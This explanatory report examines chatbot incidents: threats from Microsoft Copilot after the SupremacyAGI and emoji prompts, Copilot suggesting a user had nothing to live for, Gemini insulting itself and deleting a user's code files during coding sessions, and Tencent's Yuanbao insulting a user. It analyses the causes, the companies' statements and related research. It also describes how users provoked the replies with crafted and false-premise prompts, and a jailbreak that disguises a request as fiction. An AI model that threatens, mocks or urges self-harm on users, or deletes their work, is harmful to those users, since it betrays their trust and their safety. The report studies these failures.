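The request about emojis was enough to produce the emoji replies without the SupremacyAGI story, although Windows Central treats them as part of the SupremacyAGI craze. Windows Report's *Is Copilot not yet refined?* credits the best-known example to the Reddit user L_H-, who claimed to have severe post-traumatic stress disorder and said that emojis would cause trauma and seizures. The message itself contained emojis and warned that seeing three of them would kill the user, so it was not a plain medical request.

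Copilot expressed sympathy and promised not to use emojis. In the same reply, it apologised for having used one and added another to the apology. It kept doing this until it had counted three emojis and begged the user not to die. Then it wrote "Just kidding", said it didn't care whether the user lived or had PTSD, and called the user weak, pathetic and disposable. By the end, it was calling the user its slave and demanding love, "or else".

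Copilot wrote all of that in one reply to one message, so the user had no chance to steer it along the way. In the SupremacyAGI conversations, by contrast, some of the worst threats came in response to a follow-up question. The reply also follows a plot set up in the prompt. The user had said that three emojis would be fatal, and Copilot counted to three before its tone changed.

The best evidence on how often this happened comes from Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’*. Its reporter, Jacob Roach, assumed the screenshots were fake until he tried the prompt himself. He tried at least 20 times, with several wordings, and the disturbing replies all followed prompts that included the request about emojis. In one reply, Copilot told him to take it as a threat. Another was a long list of statements in which Copilot called itself his enemy and tormentor.

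Roach noticed that in his attempts, whenever Copilot ended its first paragraph with an emoji, the reply got worse from there. When it used no emojis, it closed the conversation and asked him to start a new topic.

He also varied the request. When he asked Copilot to avoid commas, or to answer only in exclamation points, it did surprisingly well and its replies didn't turn nasty. When he said only that emojis caused him "great distress", Copilot still used them, but it apologised and didn't produce the darker material. He thought the mention of PTSD and seizures made the replies worse. Copilot pointed him to help for people with PTSD in only one of the conversations.

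Roach's testing went further than any reported for the Gemini message. He got several hostile replies in about 20 attempts, which shows that they were not chance outputs, since a reply with a probability of one in 100 million wouldn't appear that often. But he doesn't say how many replies to each wording were hostile or harmless, so his comparisons are only impressions. He apparently made all his attempts in Copilot's Creative mode, an informal setting that already used a lot of emojis, and it's unclear whether the more sober modes behaved the same way.

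### Why one emoji might lead to threats

The most popular explanation is that Copilot was staying consistent with its own mistake. Suppose the first paragraph of a reply promises not to use emojis and then ends with one. The context now contains a user who says emojis cause seizures and a broken promise not to use them. An apology is a natural continuation, but Copilot's apologies tended to include emojis too. After the third or fourth emoji, carelessness is no longer a believable explanation. The writer appears to be harming a sick person on purpose, so text in the voice of a cruel joker becomes the likelier continuation.

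Schmidt (2023) had made a similar point in *You've never talked to a language model* about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that professed love for a journalist in February 2023. He wrote that after declaring its love, the character "has to commit to the infatuation", because people who confess a secret love don't usually drop the subject in the next line.

Some research on other models supports the general idea. Understanding AI describes work from the Anthropic Fellows program in which researchers found a pattern of internal activity in three openly available models that tracked how closely each one kept to its assistant character. This measure, which they called the Assistant Axis, fell when a simulated user talked about depression or whether AI is conscious, and the models' answers got worse as it fell. When the researchers raised it artificially, the models behaved like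 ordinary assistants again. That would fit Roach's impression that serious medical topics made things worse. But those conversations drifted over many turns, whereas Copilot went from sympathy to threats within one reply, and nobody has published such measurements for Copilot.

The LearnLM experiment on Google's forum is closer in one respect, since the model continued insults that the user had inserted into its earlier replies. But it doesn't show that something as small as a smiling face can have that effect.

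Roach's pattern is what the explanation predicts, but it doesn't establish that the emoji caused the hostility. The emoji could have been an early symptom. If random sampling had already pushed a reply towards a teasing tone, the forbidden emoji would be the first sign of that tone, and the insults would have followed even if software had deleted the emoji. Roach also couldn't see how the emoji-free conversations would have developed if they had gone on longer, because Copilot ended them. Similarly, Copilot mostly obeyed the punctuation rules, so those tests provide little evidence of what it would have done after breaking one.

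Habit alone doesn't seem to explain why Copilot used emojis despite the user's request to leave them out. Habit would make them hard to avoid, since a chatbot with a one in ten chance of ending each sentence with an emoji will use at least one in about 65% of ten-sentence replies. But commas are more common than emojis in most prose, and Copilot apparently managed to avoid those. Microsoft may have told or trained Copilot to use emojis in Creative mode, in which case the user's request conflicted with the developer's wishes. Some users guessed instead that separate software inserted the emojis and the model then produced text to account for them. There is no direct evidence for either idea, but either would be a systematic cause, and Microsoft could have checked both in its own code and instructions.

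An experiment could separate these possibilities. Engineers would take the user's message, write the first paragraph of the reply themselves, and let Copilot continue it many times, with the paragraph ending in an emoji in half the runs. If $h$ is a hostile continuation and $c$ is everything before the last character of that paragraph, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P(h \mid c, \text{emoji}) - P(h \mid c, \text{no emoji})$$

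A large $\Delta$ would mean that the slip itself pushes the reply towards hostility, while a value near zero would mean that the slip is only a symptom. The idea that the model was staying consistent with its own violation is a good explanation of the emoji replies and probably part of the truth, but nobody has tested it on the model that wrote them.

### Colin Fraser's conversation

Fraser's exchange alarmed people more than the others because it was about suicide. According to Windows Report, he asked Copilot whether he should "just end it all" and told it to answer from the heart instead of searching the internet. Copilot first said no and told him he had a lot to offer. In the next paragraph it took this back line by line, suggesting that perhaps he had nothing to live for, and ended with a devil emoji.

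The screenshot that circulated showed only part of the conversation. Fraser shared all of it, and Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* describes the rest. He had started by asking Copilot not to use emojis because they gave him panic attacks, but it used them in all six of its replies. It claimed to be a human prankster who had been trolling him and found his phobia funny, and it later said it could lie to him, insult him or hack into his devices.

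So Fraser's exchange is partly another emoji exchange. In its answer about suicide, after the reversal, Copilot told him that he could judge whether it cared only by its words and "the emojis I add". The kind paragraph ended with a smiling face and the cruel one with a devil. The answer reads as a continuation of the prankster's game, so it is weak evidence of what Copilot would have told someone who asked the same question in a new chat.

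Fraser also deliberately pushed Copilot, at one point sending more than two dozen questions in a single message. Another message implied that Copilot had already identified itself as the Joker, the Batman villain, though Fraser had never mentioned the character before. Like the SupremacyAGI prompt, this presented a false premise as shared knowledge. Gizmodo judged that Fraser did seem to be trying to confuse the chatbot, but that it had been unhinged from the start of the conversation. It is unclear from Gizmodo's account whether he sent these messages before or after the question about suicide, and only earlier messages could have influenced the answer.

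Microsoft told Gizmodo that Fraser had tried to manipulate Copilot into inappropriate replies. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) quotes Fraser's answer that there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about his method. According to a secondhand report by BTW Media, he denied using prompt injection but acknowledged testing Copilot's limits and trying to get text that Microsoft wouldn't want to see.

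These positions conflict less than they first appear to. Fraser seems to have wanted a bad reply, so his exchange was at least partly provoked, but he got it with ordinary sentences that anyone could type. Roach's trials suggest that the emoji request alone contributed a good deal, so someone who wasn't trying to get such a reply might also receive one.

### Microsoft's two statements

Microsoft first responded in a statement to Futurism about SupremacyAGI, calling it "an exploit, not a feature" and saying that the company had taken additional precautions and was investigating. On 28 February, two days after Fraser posted his screenshots, a spokesperson gave Bloomberg a longer statement, blaming a small number of crafted prompts. The spokesperson said Microsoft had strengthened its safety filters to detect and block such prompts, and that people using the service as intended would not encounter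 the behaviour.

This is a more definite explanation than Google gave for the message to Reddy, and outsiders can check parts of it.

Microsoft counted prompts, and a prompt copied by thousands of people would count only once, so the statement is compatible with a very large number of hostile replies. A rare trigger would also leave this pattern in a company's records, with a few prompts causing most of the hostile replies. The number is reassuring, as Microsoft intended, only if ordinary users are unlikely to write anything similar.

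The claim that people crafted the prompts fits the SupremacyAGI case best, because somebody invented that name and that law, and nobody would type the message by accident. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) also calls the manipulation malicious, which seems too strong for people who mostly wanted a funny screenshot.

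Even so, the SupremacyAGI prompt differed from a typical exploit, in which the user disguises a request for something forbidden. Davalos and Bass give a standard example from Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against machine learning. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb might reveal the recipe if the user asks for a captivating scene in which a character gathers the ingredients. The SupremacyAGI prompt was literally a request for friendship, with no hidden request for forbidden information.

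The emoji exchanges fit Microsoft's explanation less well. L_H-'s message, with its emojis and its fatal number, was plainly a set-up, and Roach said openly that he and the users on Reddit were trying to break Copilot. He agreed with Microsoft that someone using the chatbot normally shouldn't come across this. But an ordinary person might well ask for no emojis and give a medical reason. A blind user might ask because a screen reader announces every emoji aloud. Roach's milder wording led to unwanted emojis and apologies, not threats, which gives Microsoft some support and suggests that the extreme claims about seizures played an important part. It would take many more trials to be confident about this, and people with severe conditions do sometimes describe them in extreme terms.

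Microsoft's claim is partly right about Fraser's conversation. He was testing the chatbot and used at least one false premise. But his opening request looked just as innocent, and Copilot was already mocking him in its replies to it. Microsoft's statement also doesn't mention that he was asking about suicide. If a company accepts that people will ask its product about suicide, it can't treat such a question as outside the intended use merely because this user was a tester.

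The failure is harder to excuse because, according to Microsoft's own product description, classifiers check both users' prompts and Copilot's replies for harmful content, including self-harm. If a classifier flags something, the system can withhold the reply or move the user to another topic. A prompt that pushes the model into a strange role doesn't by itself affect a separate program that reads the finished text. Bypassing an output check usually means disguising the output, for instance in code, but Copilot wrote its threats in plain English. A crafted prompt may therefore explain why the model produced these replies, but not why the output check let them through.

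### What a crafted prompt leaves unexplained

A prompt only partly explains an output. The same words typed into a search box in 2010 would have produced a list of links. Something about Copilot in February 2024 led it to answer a complaint about a name with a threat of torture, and blaming a "crafted prompt" doesn't identify what that was.

Part of that question is where the domineering character came from. Fiction is the obvious source, as it was for Gemini's "human". Another possible source is the wide press coverage of Sydney, which could have reached Copilot through training data or search results. Microsoft had also shaped the chatbot's personality with instructions, and perhaps training, that the public hasn't seen. Roach thought the problem was peculiar to Microsoft's product. He wrote that ChatGPT and others could produce gibberish but didn't take on this sort of personality.

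According to Gizmodo, Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model made by OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. If Roach was right that the two products behaved differently, the difference would point towards what Microsoft had added around the model. But Roach doesn't describe running the same prompts through ChatGPT, so his claim is an experienced reporter's impression. A fair comparison would have required sending the emoji prompt to each product perhaps 50 times.

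It is also unclear why so many people could reproduce the replies. Strangers pasted a short paragraph, with either "Bing" or "Copilot" in the text, and got threats within a few attempts. Testing can more easily miss a failure that takes a user hours of work to trigger. The success rate is unknown, since people who got a polite answer had little reason to post it. But if a typical user needed three or four attempts, the chance per attempt was roughly a quarter to a third, which is very high for a commercial product that is supposed never to do this.

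That rate rules out chance and makes it less likely that the SupremacyAGI replies were an edge case. Users provoked them, but the replies recurred so readily that they must also have had a systematic cause.

The best defense of Microsoft, which the company didn't make, is that chatbots are meant to play roles on request. Microsoft advertised Copilot as a tool for writing stories and poems, and writing stories requires being able to write villains. People who pasted in a paragraph about compulsory worship knew what kind of reply they were inviting, and Copilot couldn't carry out its threat to send drones. On this view, the model followed an obvious cue, and its ability to play a tyrant needs no special explanation.

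Role-play probably accounts for most of the SupremacyAGI replies, but that explanation fits badly with what Microsoft said. If the replies were normal role-play, there was no safety system to bypass and nothing to patch, and Microsoft would have had no reason to call this an exploit.

The defence also depends on the user having asked for a role. The SupremacyAGI prompt at most implies that request, and users who objected to the game got harsher threats. The model couldn't easily tell whether an objection came from a person who wanted to stop or from a player staying in character, which is a good reason for a company to make stopping easy. In the emoji exchanges, users asked Copilot to leave out emojis, not to play a character. Users wouldn't expect that request to make Copilot play a villain, even if L_H-'s version hinted at a story.

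Understanding AI takes the role-play account of such episodes seriously, but adds that it doesn't much matter whether a model is only playing a part if the part leads it to do harm. In February 2024 Copilot could do little except write, so it couldn't carry out the threats it made as a fictional tyrant. But telling somebody that they may have nothing to live for can still hurt them.

### The fixes

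The SupremacyAGI prompt already seemed to have stopped working when Futurism's reporters tried it, and Microsoft later described filters that recognise and block "these types of prompts". A month afterwards, Fortune (2024) reported that the company was adding "prompt shields" to Azure AI Studio, its service for developers who build their own assistants. The shields detect deliberate attempts to make a model behave in unintended ways.

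If crafted prompts cause the hostile replies, filters that recognise and block those prompts should stop them. But the filters don't change the model, so a message that has the same effect without looking like an attack is as likely as before to get a hostile reply. People making sincere requests about emojis are the most exposed to this risk.

Microsoft said it had limited the number of turns in a session because very long chats had led to repetitive or off-key replies, which it called "conversational drift". This older safeguard could not have caught the emoji replies either, because they shifted from sympathy to threats within a single answer.

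The same document describes an automated system at Microsoft in which a program plays the part of a user, holds conversations with Copilot, and passes them to GPT-4 to label the harmful ones. Given the emoji prompt and a few variants, that system could have produced in an afternoon the counts missing from Roach's article. Microsoft said it updated these measurements whenever it changed a safeguard, so it may well have run a similar test.

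As of October 2026, no one has published a technical explanation for Copilot's threats and taunts, or evidence that removing some feature of the model or its instructions stops them. Understanding AI reports that Copilot now answers the SupremacyAGI question by stating that its name is Copilot. The change could be due to the 2024 filters, later training or a different model.

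## Gemini's repeated self-abuse, summer 2025

In the summer of 2025, people who had asked Gemini to write or fix code posted logs in which it failed, apologised and then insulted itself. Google handled this differently from the message telling a student to die. It called the behaviour a bug, gave a rough figure for how common it was and said it was working on a fix. Researchers outside the company have since produced similar self-criticism on demand, but nobody has done the same with the message to the student.

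### The reported sessions

One of the earliest examples appeared on X on 23 June 2025. Gemini told a user "I quit" and said it had made too many mistakes to be trusted and was deleting the whole project, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing*. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) reports that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created.

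The best-documented session dates from July. A Reddit user, Level-Impossible13, was using Gemini in the code editor Cursor to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Cursor was made by another company, though some coverage implied that it belonged to Google. The model edits the code, the editor runs a test and adds any error messages to the model's context, and the model tries again. The user left it running and came back to a long log.

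In PC Gamer's chronological account of the log, Gemini first wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic" about its latest rewrite. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error. After four more it announced "the moment of truth", immediately wrote "I am defeated", and then made more than 20 further attempts. It also described itself as "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". In a passage quoted in Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*, it predicted that it would have a stroke over some reversed operands, and wrote that one more careful fix would free it from "this torment". Its final report listed everything it was a disgrace to, starting with its profession and its family and continuing beyond the universe, after which it repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

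Other users got similar replies. Android Authority reports that when a Reddit user, TatoPennato, asked Gemini to merge some old files, it called itself useless and an idiot. Engadget quotes another reply in which Gemini predicted that it would end up in a padded room. The public reports cover several weeks, several users and more than one kind of coding task. PC Gamer, Engadget and Windows Central don't say which version of Gemini was involved.

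The user was away from the computer during the July session, so it is hard to see it as provoked. Logs are easy to fake, and the user expected people to doubt this one, but Google accepted the example as real. The log doesn't show everything Gemini received, though, because Cursor sends its own instructions to the model and users can add more.

### Google's explanation

Logan Kilpatrick made his remark about an "annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August, in reply to a post by the X account AISafetyMemes. He added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". A Google DeepMind spokesperson then gave Ars Technica a slightly fuller statement, which Windows Central reprints. The spokesperson said that the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that Google was still working on a fix but had already shipped updates addressing the bug in the month since the example appeared.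 The statement didn't describe the updates or the fix, and Google doesn't seem to have published any later explanation.

Google's figure of "less than 1 percent" of traffic is only an upper limit, and Google didn't say whether traffic meant requests, users or something else. Even a small share of a popular chatbot's replies is a large number. The rate could also be much higher for some users than the average over all traffic. If long coding sessions made up 2% of traffic and produced all the faulty replies, a fault in 0.5% of total traffic would affect a quarter of the traffic from those sessions.

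It is also unclear which loop Google meant, because Kilpatrick's phrase could refer to either of two problems in the July session. Cursor kept returning errors that Gemini kept trying to fix, and at the end Gemini wrote the same sentence over and over. A limit on attempts would have ended the debugging sooner, and a check for duplicated sentences would have cut off the final report, but neither would have removed the insults in between.

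### How a repetition loop works

Language models repeated themselves long before Gemini. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports a "self-reinforcement effect," in which a model becomes more likely to write a sentence the more often it has already appeared in the context. The model predicts what comes next from its context, so if the last five lines are identical, a sixth is a good guess.

Let $p_k$ be the chance that a sentence comes next when it has just appeared $k$ times in a row. Once the sentence has appeared for the first time, the probability of reaching 86 in a row is

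$$P(86 \text{ in a row}) = \prod_{k=1}^{85} p_k$$

If $p_k$ stayed at one half, the probability of 86 in a row would be about 1 in $4 \times 10^{25}$. If it instead started at one half and climbed according to $p_k = 1 - \frac{1}{2k^2}$, reaching 0.875 after the second appearance and 0.995 after the tenth, the probability would be about 36%. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why a loop that continues past its first few repeats will often run until something outside the model stops it.

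Uncertainty or a difficult task may start the loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that models can fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what to write next. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested looped more on harder mathematics problems. With sampling randomness set to zero, one small model looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

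They offer a neat explanation of why difficulty matters. Suppose that at some point in the training examples the right next step appears with probability $1-p$ and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability $p$. If the model can't tell the right step from $n-1$ other plausible ones, the best it can do is to give each of the $n$ candidates a probability of $(1-p)/n$. The easy step keeps its full probability, so it becomes the most likely choice whenever

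$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 20$, each candidate gets a probability of 0.045 and the easy step gets 0.1, although the training examples favoured the right step nine times out of ten. A model facing a stubborn bug is in a similar position, because dozens of edits look plausible and only one may work, whereas an apology is always available. This is an analogy, since Pipis and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on small models finding paths through artificial graphs. They also describe a model that repeatedly made the same mistake in a counting problem, reached the same contradiction and started again, which sounds much like a failed debugging session.

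In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how a loop begins. In the open models they examined, sentences began to repeat the same meaning before they became identical. Attempts at self-correction, along the lines of "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try", often came just before the loop. Once the repetition was exact, the model's uncertainty about the next word fell almost to zero, so random sampling was very unlikely to break the loop.

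The July log fits this sequence well. Gemini alternated between admitting defeat and trying again, then wrote a series of sentences with the same structure, calling itself a disgrace to one thing after another, and finally repeated one sentence word for word.

### Where the insults came from

The loop explains the 86 copies but not the self-abuse, because a loop can repeat any sentence. In the thread *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops* on Google's developer forum, a Google employee who was building a coding tool described a similar problem. After reading a folder of documentation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would often repeat the same sentences until the employee stopped it. The post doesn't mention any self-abuse.

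The order of events in July also suggests that the loop isn't the full explanation. Gemini called itself "an absolute fool" after only a few attempts, long before it started repeating sentences. A repetition bug alone wouldn't explain the June reply either. In its published text, Gemini resigned and announced that it was deleting the project, without repeating itself.

*Learning to Break the Loop* adds that self-reinforcement is stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with. Gemini's self-abuse may therefore have had to become fairly probable before it could repeat in a loop, so an explanation needs to cover why it was probable.

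A commenter quoted by Engadget suggested that Gemini had learned the self-abuse from programmers, who often berate themselves online when they can't fix something. That is a plausible source for the words, but every large model was trained on programmers' complaints, and they don't all write like this. Duan and colleagues gave models 700 tasks chosen to cause loops, such as long division to many digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 7.4% of them with extended reasoning off and 5.3% with it on, almost always by repeating digits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 6.7% and 4.7%. If stuck models generally tended to write self-abuse, Claude should produce it about as often as Gemini.

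### Tests of distress in Gemini and Gemma

The rejection tests by Soligo and colleagues directly compared nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two sizes of Gemma 3, and one model each from the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo families. In a typical task, the model had to reach 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without passing through 150, which is impossible, although the prompt said a solution existed. A scripted user rejected each answer, usually in neutral words. Some conditions used aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic rejections, and others replaced the puzzles with ordinary questions.

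The researchers collected 4,000 responses from each model, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them. GPT-5 mini rescored a random sample of 260, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the originals.

Gemma 3 was the most extreme case, based on its scores after eight turns. The Gemini models behaved similarly but were usually milder and more coherent. They called their own performance "unacceptable" and "inexcusable", and Flash fell into spirals of self-criticism that resembled those in the 2025 posts. In one exchange it said it would not respond to any more messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Claude's strongest reactions were mostly capital letters and the occasional "ugh".

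The models differed in how often they received high scores. Their single worst scores are a poor comparison, because Qwen and Grok each produced at least one response rated 7, the same as Gemini Flash's highest on the number puzzles. In an earlier informal test, Phi-4 multimodal, a small Microsoft model, also became increasingly distressed, though its replies soon turned into gibberish.

Two further experiments on Gemma separated possible triggers:

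- When the scripted user replied "Okay" or "Go on" instead of rejecting the answer, frustration stayed flat at about 1.7 out of 10, even on impossible puzzles. Failing repeatedly wasn't enough to cause distress.
- When the user still rejected every answer but the researchers replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a note saying they had been omitted, only about 14% of responses to the puzzles reached a score of 5 by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when Gemma could see them.

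So rejection starts the spiral, and the model's own earlier text makes it much worse. This resembles a repetition loop, except that the model repeats a tone instead of an exact sentence. The experiment removed both the emotional language and the visible record of failed attempts, so it can't show which matters more.

In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah ran the test for 20 turns and tried a milder intervention. Once Gemma had become frustrated, he rewrote all its earlier replies in a calm voice and then let the rejections continue. Gemma was strongly frustrated again within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that the distress comes from continued rejection, not from the conversation history. This seems compatible with the omission experiment, because Shah rewrote the history only once and new unhappy replies could build up, whereas Soligo and colleagues hid every reply throughout.

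Some users had suggested in 2025 that encouragement might help, and in tests on Gemma it did, up to a point. Adding reassuring remarks to the prompts lowered Gemma's average score on the three-turn puzzles from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still reached 5. When Shah replaced the blunt rejections with praise but still told Gemma it was wrong, it used an optional command to delete itself about a quarter as often on mathematical puzzles. Yet in the conversations that lasted all 20 turns, it expressed more frustration by the end than it did under plain rejection.

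Retraining worked better, although the method mattered. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm answers didn't reduce its expressions of frustration. The successful retraining used direct preference optimisation on 280 pairs, each containing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, to make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but Gemma also expressed less frustration when answering ordinary questions. Its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests didn't fall.

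The retraining mostly prevented spirals from starting and did much less to end them, which is relevant to Gemini's long logs. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

### Applying the tests to the 2025 sessions

These results make a systematic cause considerably more likely, because a chance output would be unlikely to recur in two Gemini models under controlled conditions while hardly appearing in most rival models. The tests also didn't use Cursor, so the models can produce self-criticism without Cursor's hidden instructions.

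The test results fit the July session less well on one important point. Distress in the tests depended on a user saying that the answer was wrong, but Level-Impossible13 wasn't there to say anything. Compiler errors probably had the same effect. Each time the code failed a test, an error message entered the context, and a language model may respond to that much as it does to "Wrong, try again". This guess would be easy to check by giving Gemini a bug that can't be fixed and varying whether the software returns an error, a neutral message or nothing, but no such test seems to have been published.

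The July log combined self-criticism and looping in one session, which neither line of research reproduced. Soligo and colleagues got self-criticism from Gemini but no collapse into incoherence, and Duan and colleagues got loops consisting mostly of digits. The obvious explanation is that repeated errors triggered a tendency toward self-criticism, the growing log strengthened it, and the ordinary mechanics of repetition then produced the loop. Experiments on some model support each step, but nobody has shown the whole sequence in Gemini.

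The origin of the habit is even less certain, since Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details of Gemma's training and couldn't retrain Gemini. One reader, in a comment on their own summary of the work, wondered whether Google trains its models so hard to please that they spiral when they can't do what was asked. The extravagant apologies in the Gemini transcripts fit that idea, but there is no direct evidence for it.

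Google's updates apparently didn't remove either symptom completely. The Google employee's complaint about looping mentions Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, and someone later replied in the thread that the bug was still there. Soligo and colleagues compared Gemini with GPT-5.2, which didn't exist in August 2025, so they probably tested Gemini months after the updates, and they still found the self-criticism. Google may have fixed a narrower fault than the one people complained about, or applied the fix only to some products.

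Gemma has since improved, but outsiders don't know why. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4. Frustration still rose over the conversation, but far less than in Gemma 3, and the model never chose to delete itself. When they rewrote its first six replies to sound frustrated, it mostly returned to a calm tone, whereas Gemma 3 had kept sounding frustrated. They suspect that Gemma 4 keeps more firmly to its assistant character, but they found no clear reason for the change and didn't test Gemini.

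## Tencent's Yuanbao insults its users, January and February 2026

In January 2026, Tencent's Yuanbao insulted a user who had asked it for a series of changes to some code. Tencent called this a rare accident. Six weeks later, Yuanbao put an obscenity on a man's New Year greeting, and Tencent gave a different explanation.

According to The Star, Tencent launched the Yuanbao app in May 2024, built it into the messaging service WeChat, and lets users choose between its own Hunyuan model and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tencent doesn't seem to have said which model produced either insult.

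### The coding session

A user with the handle Jianghan posted the January exchange on RedNote on 2 January. Jianghan wanted working code for an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double clicks, according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). The user reported two outbursts within two hours and supplied screenshots and a screen recording. Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, adds that the user denied using any banned words, sensitive topics or special characters.

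The English reports quote only fragments of the insults. 世界新聞網's Chinese article *改代碼卻被AI狂罵「傻逼」 網友質疑：這是員工冒充吧* gives a fuller text. In one reply, Yuanbao called Jianghan the fussiest user it had ever seen and asked if all this changing back and forth wasn't annoying. It complained that Jianghan wanted the numbers moved when the emojis weren't even displaying properly, and asked if Jianghan couldn't adjust the CSS (the code that controls a page's appearance) alone. The other reply called the request idiotic, recommended a plug-in, accused Jianghan of wasting people's time every day, and ended with "Get lost".

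Yuanbao complained about the emojis, the numbers and the repeated changes, in language a tired programmer might use with a difficult client. The model was evidently still following the conversation, and a fault that scrambled its choice of words would be unlikely to produce such relevant complaints. Gemini's message to Reddy, by contrast, had nothing to do with his quiz.

世界新聞網 describes a third screenshot, filled with the letter "b". This might be gibberish or an insult, since Chinese internet users write "b" for a vulgar word. Jianghan complained in the post of both abuse and "random replies". The repetition resembles the loops in which Gemini got stuck, and suggests that something was going wrong with the session besides the insults. The English-language reports leave this screenshot out, and no account specifies when it appeared relative to the insults.

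Many readers thought a person had written the replies. One pointed out that the text used spaces in place of punctuation, as lazy typists do. Zhitongcaijing reports that in December 2025 people had already accused Tencent of having editors write Yuanbao's replies on social platforms in shifts, because the replies were so warm and chatty. Tencent answered that the model alone produced everything labelled "content generated by AI". It is very unlikely that people wrote the January replies either. Staff couldn't debug code by hand for an app with tens of millions of users, and a model that has learned from people's casual messages can also leave out punctuation.

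TechNode attributed the screenshots to "multiple users", but this is probably a mistake. TechNode drew on the Chinese site IThome, and 世界新聞網, which also used IThome, describes only one user. The number matters because separate users getting the same abuse would point strongly to a systematic cause.

### Tencent's reply in January

Tencent replied in the comments under the post on Saturday. The company said it had checked the logs and that the outburst was a "low-probability" abnormal output, unrelated to the user's actions and not written by a human. It said it had started an internal investigation.

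Of the companies in the four episodes, only Tencent expressly said that the user had not provoked the chatbot. Someone could have asked Yuanbao to be rude earlier in the conversation, then cropped that request out of the screenshots. Chinese users do ask chatbots to be rude for fun, according to *騰訊生成式AI大翻車！嗆使用者「天天浪費別人時間」 官方稱屬小機率異常*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Tencent said its logs showed no such request, and that statement deserves some weight because it would have been convenient for the company to blame the user.

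How much weight Tencent's conclusion deserves depends on whose logs it checked. According to 聯合新聞網, Tencent first denied that a person had replied, asked the user, Jianghan, for records of the session, and announced its conclusion after comparing those records. Other outlets quote Tencent as referring only to "the log". If the company relied on what Jianghan sent, it could have missed anything Jianghan left out. But it may have needed the details only to find the right session on its own servers.

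The claim of low probability has weaker support. Tencent could learn from its logs what the user typed and which program answered, but not how often the same conversation would end in an insult. To estimate that, it would have had to rerun the conversation many times, or at least count similar insults in its records. It could have done a quick search by Saturday, but it published no figure. It also called the output a rare anomaly in the same comment that announced the investigation, before it could have had the results.

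"Nothing to do with the user's actions" is also ambiguous. It seems right that Jianghan was not to blame, but Jianghan's requests were part of the cause, because the insults were about those requests and Yuanbao would not have written the insults without them.

### Two outbursts in two hours

Some of the readers quoted by 世界新聞網 asked how something of low probability could happen twice in two hours. Their objection can be put into numbers. Suppose that each reply has a 1 in 10 million chance of being an outburst, that a two-hour session contains 50 replies, and that no reply affects any other. There are 1,225 ways to pick two replies out of 50, so

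$$P(\text{two or more outbursts}) \approx \binom{50}{2}\,p^2 = 1225 \times (10^{-7})^2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-11}$$

This is about 1.2 in 100 billion. At 10 million such sessions a day, a session with two outbursts would occur about once every 22 years.

The figure of 10 million sessions is high, which favors Tencent. Yuanbao ranked third among Chinese AI apps in December 2025, behind DeepSeek's app, which had 81.56 million weekly users, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile reported in The Star. Very few of Yuanbao's users can have exchanged 50 messages in one session.

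The rate of 1 in 10 million is invented, and it matters more because the result depends on its square. At 1 in a million, a pair would turn up about every 82 days, so seeing one would not be surprising. But Yuanbao would then also insult about 500 people a day once each, or roughly 41,000 single outbursts for every pair. At the lower rate, there would be about 408,000. People who get two insults are more likely to post about them, but even if they were 100 times more likely, hundreds of single cases should have become public for each pair. The Star knew of no report of Yuanbao insulting anyone before this pair.

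The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that no reply affects any other. As in the shared Gemini chat, a first insult stays in the context and makes another more likely. Let $q$ be the chance that a first outburst leads to at least one more before the session ends. Then

$$P(\text{two or more outbursts}) \approx 50\,p\,q$$

With $p$ still at 1 in 10 million and $q$ at one in four, the same service would produce about 12 pairs a day instead of one every 22 years. Even if $q$ were only one in a thousand, it would produce a pair about every 20 days.

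So there is good evidence that the two outbursts weren't separate accidents, but they don't show what connected them. The first could have been as improbable as Tencent said, and then caused the second. Or something in Jianghan's session, such as the code, the long series of changes or a faulty server, could have made both likely from the start. The rate of such replies can vary greatly between conversations.

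Knowing whether both insults occurred in the same chat would help to decide between these explanations, and Tencent's logs should contain that information. If Jianghan opened a new chat after the first insult, that insult would normally no longer have been in the context (unless the app carried something over), and the connection would have to lie in the code, the requests or the software. The press accounts give the interval of two hours, but not whether the chat was the same or how many ordinary replies came in between. Two insults in consecutive replies would fit the idea that the first led to the second better than two insults separated by an hour of polite, competent help, because the helpful replies would also have been in the context and would have pulled the model back towards its usual tone.

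### The New Year greeting

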